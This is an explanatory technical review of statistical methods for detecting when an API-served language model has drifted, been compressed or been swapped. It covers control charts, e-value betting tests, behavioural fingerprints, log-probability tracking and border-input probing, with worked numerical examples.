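The rank test requires a trusted copy of the model, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. The other tests can compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. This can detect drift but cannot show that the endpoint originally served the advertised model.

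The position-matching kernel compares answers one position at a time. Suppose a model answers "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, then switches to "red bus" and "blue car". Each word is as common in its position as before, so the expected MMD is zero even though every answer is new. An embedding might reflect that change but not a wrong figure in a long financial summary. Rauba and colleagues, whose test compares the similarities of embedded answers, therefore take a negative result to mean only that there is no shift that their similarity measure can detect.

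The choice of prompts affects a test's ability to detect a difference as much as the choice of measure does. With the same Llama-3 8B model and the same kernel, Gao and colleagues detected 8-bit compression in 11% of tests with English Wikipedia excerpts, 32% with coding problems and 100% with French excerpts. They found no simple rule for predicting which prompts work best, such as open-ended tasks being harder. Monitoring prompts should include the tasks users care about, and a pilot with a deliberately altered model can show whether the prompts are sensitive enough.

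Evaluators can also use a language model to look for differences. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a model reads about 20 pairs of outputs and describes a possible difference between them. A separate blinded test then checks for that difference on other prompts. The test must use new prompts because some difference will appear in any small set of examples.

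Another option is to avoid free text. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from five short lists, such as letters or colours, 50 times each. They compare the counts with a stored baseline using a chi-squared test, which adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the options. These 250 requests distinguished nearly all of 240 pairings of 16 models and cost less than five cents per model for the four models they priced. A changed setting can also trigger the test, even if the model is the same.

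Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on the purpose. An evaluator monitoring a system for drift wants to know if the provider has changed the temperature or added instructions, but an auditor who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model wants to ignore such changes, because honest providers also use different settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, widened the thresholds of several tests to allow for 16 to 18 legitimate configurations. Their adapted versions of MMD and the rank test then had no power to detect a substitute that received 10% of 200 requests.

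Their own method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers, then counts the individual answers that remain improbable under the claimed model. It detected the same substitutions 33% of the time for a Qwen model and 89% for a Gemma model. But when the substitute was the previous Qwen release on the developer's own platform and the answers were long, its detection rate never exceeded 7%.

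### A significant distance can be small

As with scores, enough data makes even a trivial difference significant. In a K-S test on two samples of n texts each, D is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). That threshold is 0.19 with 100 texts per sample, 0.018 with 11,000 and 0.013 with 22,000. In Dima and colleagues' results, a D of 0.015, which means the cumulative shares differed by at most 1.5 percentage points, was significant with 22,000 texts but not with 11,000.

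The p-value therefore doesn't measure how large the difference is. The distance between the two sets of outputs does, but most distances have no natural unit, so it helps to compare them with the effects of known changes. Gao and colleagues estimated an MMD of 0.03 between Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B and the original, the same as between the original and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from a different company.

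Even a large distance does not show whether the outputs have become better or worse. Across pairs of model versions, differences in MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap in their accuracy on coding problems. On those problems, the test almost always distinguished two versions of Llama-3.1 8B from the 32-bit original. Fireworks' version solved 68% of the problems, against 67% for the original, while Groq's solved 26%.

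## How can a system be tested every day without false alarms piling up?

Suppose an evaluator compares a model with its baseline every day, using a test with a false alarm rate of 5%. If the tests are independent and the model never changes, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate produces about 18 false alarms a year on average. Dividing the 5% by 30 would hold the risk of a false alarm to 5% a month, but false alarms would still accumulate because monitoring continues indefinitely. A better quantity to control is the *average time to false alarm*, which quality engineers call the in-control average run length. For independent tests, it is 1 divided by the false alarm rate, so the daily test gives a false alarm every 20 days on average. The evaluator has to balance this time against the *detection delay*, the average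 time between a real change and the alarm, because a stricter threshold lengthens both.

### Control charts

Factories use control charts to monitor production in the same way. The simplest, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single result lies more than three standard deviations from the baseline. As *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* explains, a normally distributed result has a 0.0027 probability of falling that far out by chance, so a false alarm occurs on average once every 1/0.0027, or about 370, results.

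The 50-item test in the earlier example had a baseline of 58% and a standard deviation of 3.5 points between runs on the same items. With one run a day, the three-sigma limits are 47.5% and 68.5%. If the model's true score falls by 3.5 points, most runs still land well inside these limits, and the alarm takes 44 days on average to go off.

A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart detects small changes sooner because it adds up evidence from successive days. To watch for a fall, the evaluator calculates

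S today = max(0, S yesterday + baseline − score − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes the sum drift downwards while nothing has changed, and the maximum stops it from going below zero, so a long run of good days cannot build up credit that hides a later fall. Common choices are half a standard deviation for k and five standard deviations for h, here 1.75 and 17.5 points. The table follows some invented scores from a model that gets worse on day 4.

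| Day | Score | 58 − score − 1.75 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | −3.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 58% | −1.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 54% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 52% | 4.25 | 6.50 |
| 6 | 56% | 0.25 | 6.75 |
| 7 | 52% | 4.25 | 11.00 |
| 8 | 58% | −1.75 | 9.25 |
| 9 | 52% | 4.25 | 13.50 |
| 10 | 54% | 2.25 | 15.75 |
| 11 | 52% | 4.25 | 20.00 (alarm) |

No single score comes near the three-sigma limit of 47.5%, but the sum crosses its threshold on the eighth day after the fall. The change probably happened just after day 3, when the sum was last zero. Dividing the final sum by the eight days since then and adding back k gives an estimated fall of 20/8 + 1.75 = 4.25 points.

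A second sum with the signs reversed tracks rises. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares this two-sided CUSUM with the Shewhart chart and with an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). The EWMA here gives each new result a weight of 0.2 and the previous average a weight of 0.8.

| True change, in standard deviations | In the 50-item example | Shewhart: average days to alarm | CUSUM | EWMA |
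|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 0 points | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM detects a one-sigma change about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large changes, so engineers often run both. Starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma change from 10.4 days to 6.4, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 days to 430. This is useful just after a repair, when engineers want to know quickly whether it worked.

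According to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), k should be half the change that the evaluator most wants to detect, because this value detects that change fastest among all charts with the same average time to false alarm. There is no universal choice of the threshold h. *KAISEN* (2026), which uses CUSUM to monitor the fairness of models that predict clinical risk, tried three thresholds in 48 runs and recommends none of them as a default. It advises setting a target for false alarms in advance and calibrating the threshold on unchanged data from the system itself.

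### Independence and a stable baseline

The run lengths in the table assume that daily results are independent, normally distributed and compared with an exactly known baseline. Minitab's *Assistant Variables Control Charts* says control charts work best when the first two conditions hold. If an overloaded server lowers scores for a week, the daily results are not independent, but CUSUM adds up the seven low scores as if each were new evidence. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that dependence is normal in deployed systems, because users adapt their prompts to earlier answers and the systems draw on tools and documents that change.

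Errors in the baseline can matter even more. If the 58% comes from five runs, its standard error is 1.6 points, or about 0.45 standard deviations of a single run. If the baseline is off by that much, the error has the same effect as a small permanent change, and the CUSUM chart raises an alarm after about 48 days on average instead of 465. Underestimating the standard deviation also causes false alarms. An estimate that is 10% too low cuts the average time to a false alarm on a Shewhart chart from 370 days to 144.

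Widening the limits can allow for this uncertainty, and a larger baseline also helps. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with 100 baseline observations, where limits about 15% wider ensure an average time to false alarm of at least 465 with 90% confidence.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most one when nothing has changed. It can be understood as the payoff from a £1 bet that something has changed, at odds that are fair if nothing has.

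For example, suppose a model has always passed an item in 90% of attempts, and the evaluator suspects that the rate has fallen to 70%. A suitable bet multiplies the stake by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 after a pass and by 0.3/0.1 = 3 after a failure. If the rate is still 90%, the average payoff is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the evaluator gains nothing on average. If they reinvest everything each time, £1 changes as follows:

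| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Wealth | £0.78 | £2.33 | £1.81 | £5.44 | £16.33 | £12.70 | £38.11 |

Multiplying the payoffs is valid if the evaluator fixes each bet before seeing the next result and if, when nothing has changed, each payoff averages at most one *given everything observed so far*. The evaluator may use past results to size each bet. No betting strategy can then make the wealth grow on average while the model stays the same.

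By *Ville's inequality*, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the model is unchanged. With α = 1/20, the evaluator stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches £20. If this happened with probability p for an unchanged model, the average final wealth would be at least 20p. But the average cannot exceed £1, so p is at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore check the wealth after every attempt, stop at any time and keep the total false alarm rate at or below 5%. In the example, they would raise an alarm after the seventh attempt.

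*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compares this betting method with ordinary repeated testing. A model judge repeatedly marked a fixed set of answers that humans had already marked, and each method was used to check for changes in the gap between the judge's marks and the human ones. A z-test at the 5% level, repeated on recent data after every new mark, raised a false alarm in 75% of 60 streams without any change. The betting method raised one in 3%. A method related to CUSUM, calibrated on separate unchanged data, had a false alarm rate of 8%, but it detected a real update of the judge in only 8% of streams, compared with 97% for the betting method. On a second dataset, the detection rates were 40% for the CUSUM-related method and 83% for the betting method.

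Li's simulation reused stored marks, so its baseline was exact. In live monitoring, an unchanged judge would give slightly different marks each time, so the baseline would contain some error. A bettor who plays long enough will eventually profit from that error even if the judge never changes. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes a similar weakness in a monitor that estimates the no-change distribution from a calibration sample. The monitor's guarantee then holds only with high probability over the choice of sample.

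A bet also loses money while the rate stays the same. In the 90% example, it typically shrinks by about 11% per attempt. If the rate falls to 70% after 100 attempts without a change, the bet needs roughly 95 more attempts to recover and reach £20, whereas a new bet would need about 20. *E-detectors* (2022) solves this by starting a new bet at every step. One version follows the most successful bet, as CUSUM does, and another adds all the bets together. An alarm threshold of 365 then ensures an average of at least 365 tests before a false alarm.

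This guarantee is weaker than the one from Ville's inequality, since a false alarm will probably happen eventually. A monitor can instead limit the chance of ever raising one, but its detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors were the first methods with a proven average time to false alarm for many problems where the shape of the distribution is unknown. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends them to cases where the baseline distribution itself is unknown.

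The ordinary CUSUM chart is a special case of this approach. With k at half a standard deviation, the sum is the logarithm of the wealth from the best bet on a change of one standard deviation, and h = 5 corresponds to a wealth of e⁵, or about 148. The general theory therefore guarantees at least 148 days between false alarms on average, while the true average for a one-sided chart with normal data is about 930. A threshold based on the general theory requires weaker assumptions but is often stricter than necessary.

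### An auditing test for changes in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply betting to comparisons between an original model and a possibly altered one. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on the results so far, looks for a pattern in the scores that distinguishes the models. The wealth is then multiplied by

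(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε

The test reports a change when the wealth reaches 20, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%. The network adds new results to its training data only after betting on them, so its bets improve as data accumulate but never depend on the results being bet on. Limits on the size of φ keep the wealth positive.

The tolerance ε sets how much change the evaluator will accept. At ε = 0, the test checks for any difference in the distribution of scores. A positive ε is subtracted from the return on every bet, so the wealth can grow on average only if the network's advantage exceeds ε.

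In the toxicity experiments, Richter and colleagues trained three models on unsafe answers to remove their safety behaviour and saved each one at ten stages. With ε = 0 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. More toxic versions needed fewer prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the test raised one false alarm in 24 trials for Llama and none for Mistral or Gemma. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every batch raised two for Llama, none for Mistral and two for Gemma. These counts are too small to show a difference between the methods, so Li's comparison is better evidence that repeated testing does harm.

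Richter and colleagues then trained a separate version of Llama on each of five groups of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics or converting code to text, and checked whether its toxicity had changed as a side effect. They set ε to 0.0038, the measured distance between the original model's outputs under two sampling configurations. With 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five altered models in every trial. It detected each model less often as they raised ε towards that model's true distance from the original.

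For translation, the tolerance ε was the change in score produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test distinguished Llama3-8B from Aya-23-8B, a specialist multilingual model, in nearly all of 32 trials after only 100 prompts. In a comparison of larger models, worked examples had a much bigger effect, which raised ε from 0.0072 to 0.0604. The test then found no significant change in ten trials of up to 600 prompts, even though the average translation score was 0.079 for one model and 0.123 for the other. That result was correct for such a large tolerance, but it shows how easily the test can miss a large difference when the tolerance is based on prompting.

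The estimated distance also kept rising as Richter and colleagues trained the network on more data, so a value of ε chosen with one amount of data may be too strict or too lenient with another. They warn that the test can miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger.

The method needs fresh answers from the original model, which an outside evaluator cannot get if the provider has withdrawn the model. The evaluator can use stored answers instead, provided each is used only once, but the test must end when they run out.

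### Stability Monitor

Project VAIL's Stability Monitor, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, reuses one stored baseline. It sends an endpoint 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts the answers into embeddings, which together form a *fingerprint*. Every few hours it takes a new fingerprint and compares it with the baseline, using energy distance and a permutation test to get a p-value. It combines successive p-values using e-value methods. When the evidence passes a threshold, it records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

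To test the system, Leshin and colleagues altered a model on their own server while Stability Monitor took a fingerprint every hour.

| Change | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|
| Different model family (Qwen to Llama) | 1 |
| New version (Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B) | 1 |
| Different serving software (vLLM to Transformers) | 1 |
| Compression from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers | 1 |
| Temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

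The temperature change took 18 hours and 14,400 requests to detect. A single fingerprint was apparently too small to reveal it, so the system had to accumulate evidence. Each alteration produced exactly one alarm. But the unchanged model ran for only a few fingerprints beforehand, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms over months.

In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several providers of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, while nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered an alarm. In a two-day comparison that month, each selected provider's fingerprints resembled one another more than they resembled any other provider's. In December the system reported a change at a third provider, Parasail, which confirmed it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

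The Parasail case shows that the system can detect a real event from outside. DeepInfra's result is harder to interpret because a provider that sends requests to a varying mixture of machines may never settle into one distribution. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a change harder to distinguish from permanent instability.

### Can p-values that share a baseline be combined?

Stability Monitor compares each new fingerprint with the same baseline fingerprint until the next alarm. If that baseline happens to be unusual, all later fingerprints will seem to differ from it. Each p-value is still valid by itself, but after several low ones the next is likely to be low too. The next e-value then averages more than one given the earlier p-values, which breaks the condition for multiplying e-values together.

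*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves the closely related result that p-values ranking new observations against one shared calibration set are positively correlated. This correlation makes Fisher's method, which combines p-values by adding their logarithms, give too many false alarms. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) gives a corrected threshold that depends on the ratio of tests to calibration observations. With 100 of each, the correction raises the threshold from 234 to 248. Without it, the false alarm rate would be about 12% instead of 5%. In monitoring, the ratio of tests to calibration observations keeps growing as long as the baseline stays the same.

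Suppose each fingerprint is a single normally distributed number and the monitor converts p-values to e-values with a common formula, e = 1/(2√p). About 16% of baselines would then be so unusual that the product of e-values would eventually cross any threshold, even if the model never changed. Real fingerprints contain far more information, so the true figure could be quite different. Moonshot's record shows that a shared baseline does not always cause false alarms, and an unlucky baseline is unlikely to explain DeepInfra's almost continuous ones.

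*Behavioral Fingerprints* does not settle the matter because it leaves out the formula for converting p-values to e-values, the alarm threshold and the number of random divisions in the permutation test. These choices affect one another. With the formula above and a threshold of 20, a single fingerprint can raise an alarm only if its p-value is at most 1/1,600, which requires at least 1,599 random divisions. Leshin and colleagues also describe their p-value without the correction that keeps it above zero, and the formula above would turn a p-value of zero into an infinite e-value.

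There are several ways to avoid the problem:

- A baseline ten times the size of each later fingerprint reduces the correlation between comparisons from about 0.5 to 0.09, but does not remove it.
- Averaging e-values with weights fixed in advance is valid whatever their dependence, but evidence accumulates much more slowly than by multiplication.
- Comparing each new fingerprint with all the earlier ones pooled together makes successive p-values independent when nothing has changed. After a change, however, the altered outputs gradually enter the pool and weaken the signal.

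### Many items and many endpoints

Monitoring more things also produces more false alarms. An evaluator who watches 50 endpoints with separate three-sigma charts should expect a false alarm about every seven days. For a betting method, the Bonferroni correction multiplies the alarm threshold by the number of tests. Li monitored five qualities of an assistant's answers in each of six topics. To hold the total false alarm rate to 10%, Li set the threshold for each of the 30 combinations at 300 instead of 10. Because the winnings from successful bets grow exponentially, reaching 300 takes only about two and a half times as long as reaching 10.

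Pooling the topics would avoid the higher threshold but can hide a problem confined to one topic. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop in quality in a single topic, while separate monitors detected it with the same budget.

With many endpoints, an evaluator may accept a few false alarms as long as most alarms are real. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest that is no greater than its rank × α/m, and reports it and all smaller ones. Suppose four of 20 endpoints have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the rest have p-values above 0.05. At a 5% rate, the first four limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the procedure reports three endpoints. Bonferroni would apply the 0.0025 limit to all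 20 and report only one.

A shared baseline is less of a problem here. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate when the p-values come from rankings against the same calibration set, because the correlation this creates is harmless. But the guarantee covers only a single round of tests, so false alarms still accumulate when the procedure is repeated every day.

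### When to renew the baseline

A baseline that follows recent results adapts to accepted changes but can hide a slow decline. Suppose a model's expected score falls by 0.1 points a day. After 90 days the score has dropped 9 points, yet it has never been more than about 0.4 points below its average over the previous seven days. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes the same trade-off for groups of AI agents. Fixed baselines raise alarms when agents legitimately learn, while constantly updated ones fail to detect an attacker who moves slowly enough.

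Stability Monitor renews its baseline only after an alarm, so a slow drift can build up until it becomes detectable. But after each renewal, comparisons no longer measure the total drift from the original baseline. The new baseline is also a single fingerprint, taken when the endpoint may be unstable. If an endpoint alternates between two configurations, each switch can trigger an alarm and reset the baseline to the current configuration, so the next switch can trigger another alarm. This might explain DeepInfra's record, although Leshin and colleagues did not test it.

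An evaluator can reduce these risks by replacing the baseline only after investigating the change and deciding to accept it, and by collecting the new baseline over several days. They should also keep the original baseline and compare the current system with it regularly, say once a month. These comparisons are extra tests, so they need their own share of the permitted false alarm rate.

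## How few queries are needed to notice that a served model has changed?

Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests for each fingerprint, which gets expensive when an evaluator monitors many endpoints continuously. Running benchmarks costs even more. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

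Benchmarks are also insensitive to small changes. The harness scores each answer as right or wrong, so a model can become noticeably less sure of an answer without changing the score. Even a five-point drop usually goes unnoticed in a single run of a 100-item test, as the power calculations showed.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model has changed needs much less text. Compressing a model or training it further alters most of its parameters, which slightly shifts the next-token probabilities after almost any prompt, even a meaningless one. A single token of output can therefore be enough to detect the change if the evaluator can measure the shift precisely.

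### Log probability tracking

Some providers return the *log probabilities* of the most likely tokens along with the text. These are natural logarithms, so a probability of 50% becomes −0.69 and 1% becomes −4.61. Chauvin and colleagues send an endpoint the letter "x", request one token and record the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates, depending on the provider. The values fluctuate between identical requests because of rounding errors, so a simple check for equality would raise constant alarms. The method compares averages instead:

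S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

Suppose the list contains two tokens, with mean log probabilities of −0.50 and −1.20 before and −0.56 and −1.10 after. Then S is (0.06 + 0.10)/2 = 0.08. If a token is missing from one response, it receives the lowest log probability in that response, because its true value cannot be higher. A permutation test shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

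To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that produces 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies are trained further on 1 to 512 conversations, either by updating all their parameters or with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Others have between 0.1% and 100% of their parameters removed, or random noise added to their parameters. The table shows results for five models and 290 copies, with ten responses per prompt from each version. AUC here is the probability that an altered copy produces a larger test statistic than an unaltered one. Model Equality Testing is Gao and colleagues' method of comparing texts position by position.

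| Method | Prompts | Tokens per answer | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 1 | 1 | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice algebra questions | 100 | 5 | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 | 50 | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the overall AUC doesn't establish that log probabilities beat the algebra questions. The advantage of log probabilities is clearer for small changes. Log probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when a copy had lost 0.1% of its parameters, while the algebra questions needed a loss of about 6% and Model Equality Testing needed a loss of half. Log probability tracking also detected a single step of ordinary training. LoRA changes were hard for every method to detect, probably because they are so small. In one Qwen model, a LoRA step moved the parameters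 about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

The annual costs are based on collecting one response to each prompt every hour, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Ten new responses therefore take ten hours to collect. Collecting ten every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months. They had no record of real changes to check against, so they were cautious about what they flagged. They compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24, and flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

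An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities have typically changed by a factor of 2.7, so this rule would probably miss many of the subtle changes in TinyChange. The alarms remain unconfirmed. Chauvin and colleagues contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two declined to give details and two did not reply. One alarm probably came from a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text, since the probabilities stayed the same.

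The main obstacle is access. Only 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also block short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring an output limit of at least 16 tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. If the model generates all 16 tokens, each request costs about 12 times as much.

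### Why a tie between two tokens is so sensitive

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, presents a method that works with endpoints that return only text. The method relies on *border inputs*, prompts where two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely next token.

A model gives each possible token a score called a logit, and software converts each logit z into a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and their logits differ by g, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). If they are tied, each has a 50% chance at any temperature. Suppose an update breaks the tie by raising one logit by 0.05. That token's probability rises to 51.2% at temperature 1, but to 99.3% at temperature 0.01. Detecting the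 update would therefore take thousands of samples at temperature 1 but only a handful at temperature 0.01.

Chauvin and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which determines how well the best possible test can detect a small change:

SNR² = (Jh)′ Σ (Jh) / T²

The vector h is the direction in which the model's parameters move, and the matrix J converts that movement into shifts in the logits. The matrix Σ describes the randomness of the token choice. It has p(1 − p) on the diagonal for a token with probability p, and −pq elsewhere for two tokens with probabilities p and q. The prime mark turns a column of numbers into a row, so the result is a single number. In words, SNR² is the variance of the logit shifts across tokens drawn from the model, divided by the square of the temperature. With two leading tokens, it becomes

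SNR² = p(1 − p) × (difference between the two logit shifts)² / T²

When two logits are tied, p stays at one half as the temperature T falls, so SNR² grows without limit, in proportion to 1/T², unless the change shifts both logits by exactly the same amount. If one token leads by g, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−g/T), which falls much faster than 1/T² rises. SNR² then approaches zero because the model gives the same token every time, before and after the change.

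The next table applies the formula to an update that shifts the difference between two logits by 0.01. It shows the number of samples, 6.2/SNR², that an evaluator with a perfectly known baseline would need for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Temperature | Exact tie | One token ahead by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 247,000 | 263,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 93,000 |
| 0.01 | 25 | about 3 × 10²² |

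Two logits would almost never be exactly equal if they could take any value. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the many ties they observed to rounding, which can make two close logits equal, and to small fluctuations between identical requests, which can give either token the higher logit.

### The B3IT procedure

The method that uses these prompts is Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT):

1. Send an endpoint many very short prompts, usually single tokens, three times each at temperature zero or the lowest setting available.
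2. Keep any prompt that produces more than one first token, and stop after finding five.
3. Send each of the five 50 times and store the results as a reference.
4. At every later check, send each prompt three times, for a total of 15 requests.
5. Calculate the total variation distance between the new and reference answers to each prompt, and average the five distances.
6. Report a change if the average exceeds a threshold.

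Three attempts per candidate are slightly better than two. If a fraction f of candidates are border inputs with two equally likely outputs, two attempts reveal half of them, so finding one takes 2/(0.5f) = 4/f requests on average. Three attempts reveal three quarters of them, and finding one would again take 3/(0.75f) = 4/f requests, but the evaluator can skip the third attempt whenever the first two differ, which saves an average of two thirds of a request per border input found. A fourth attempt would help only if more than 75% of candidates were border inputs.

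### Error rates with three new samples

The theory suggests a stricter test than the average distance, which reports a change whenever a token appears in one set of answers but not the other. If k tokens are equally likely, with n₁ reference samples and n₂ new ones, its false alarm rate is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

For two tied tokens, 50 reference samples and three new ones, this is

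2 × (1/2)⁵⁰ + 2 × (1/2)³ ≈ 25%

The first term is negligible. The second is the chance that three fair coin tosses all land the same way, which would leave one of the two tokens out of the new answers. The strict test would therefore raise a false alarm on one prompt in four, and with five prompts it would raise at least one false alarm 76% of the time. But it would almost never miss a real change that left only one of the two tokens, because all 50 reference samples would have to show that same token, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵.

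Averaging distances over several prompts reduces the false alarms. If the reference is evenly split, three new answers that divide two to one have a distance of 1/6 from it, and three identical answers have a distance of 1/2. An unchanged prompt therefore has an average distance of 0.25, while a prompt that has collapsed to one of its two tokens always has a distance of 0.5. Five unchanged prompts average 0.5 only if each gives three identical answers, which happens about 0.1% of the time. With hourly checks, that would still cause a false alarm about every six weeks, so a live monitor should also require a change to persist before raising an alarm.

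Taking ten new samples per prompt would cut the strict test's false alarm rate on one prompt to 0.2%, but would more than triple the cost. Adding prompts is a better use of requests than adding samples. In experiments by Chauvin and colleagues, sampling five prompts ten times each detected changes better than sampling one prompt 50 times.

### Results on altered models and live endpoints

Those experiments used TinyChange copies of nine open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and extended the benchmark to much smaller changes. Of 20,000 candidate prompts per model, between 105 and 1,182 were border inputs. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At the same cost, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, the next-best method that needs only text, reached 0.61, and it cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. For copies trained on a single conversation, B3IT's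 AUC was 0.87.

Log probability tracking was still somewhat more accurate. It is also cheaper, though the quoted prices overstate the difference, because $2.2 covers a complete B3IT check every hour and $0.14 covers only one log probability request. An AUC of 0.9 is not enough to make hourly alarms trustworthy, because a monitor that checks 8,760 times a year needs a threshold with a very low false alarm rate.

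With 1,000 candidate prompts, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints, and with 2,000 on 76%. They left out endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so these rates may not hold for the most expensive models. An earlier search that included some of those models found 50 border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's endpoint but none for the same model on Amazon Bedrock.

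That earlier search covered 93 endpoints, and 53 of them had at least one border input. Chauvin and colleagues checked these 53 once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. This rule is strict, because an evenly split prompt that starts returning only one of its usual tokens has a distance of exactly 0.5. The average can exceed 0.5 only if some prompts switch to their rarer token or to a new one.

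A public record directly supports one of the eight alarms. Together AI lists a redirect from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters, and its changelog dates the switch to January 29, 2026. Two other alarms concerned DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to a newer version six days before the Mistral switch, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two providers may have done the same, though evidence from a different company is weaker. The remaining five alarms have no confirmed explanation.

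Checking these endpoints hourly would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, and the initial search and reference samples cost less than half a cent. The low starting cost matters because a border input for one model is only slightly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model. An update can also break the ties, after which the old prompts may always produce the same token and miss the next change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* notes that the evaluator may then have to search again, whereas Stability Monitor keeps the same prompts for every endpoint.

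### Tests that identify the model

Miao and colleagues' October 2026 test has a model pick from five short lists and needs neither log probabilities nor border inputs. They designed it to audit relay services, which resell access to other companies' models. The evaluator first collects 1,000 answers per list from a trusted endpoint, at a one-time cost of $0.06 to $0.96 for the four models the researchers priced. Each later audit collects 50 answers per list and costs $0.003 to $0.048.

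The *Cauchy combination test* merges the p-values from the five lists:

C = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p))

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(C)/π

The tangent becomes very large when p is close to zero, so one list with a very small p-value can outweigh several with moderate ones. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, C is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005. The method also tolerates some dependence between the lists, which might arise because the same server answered all the requests.

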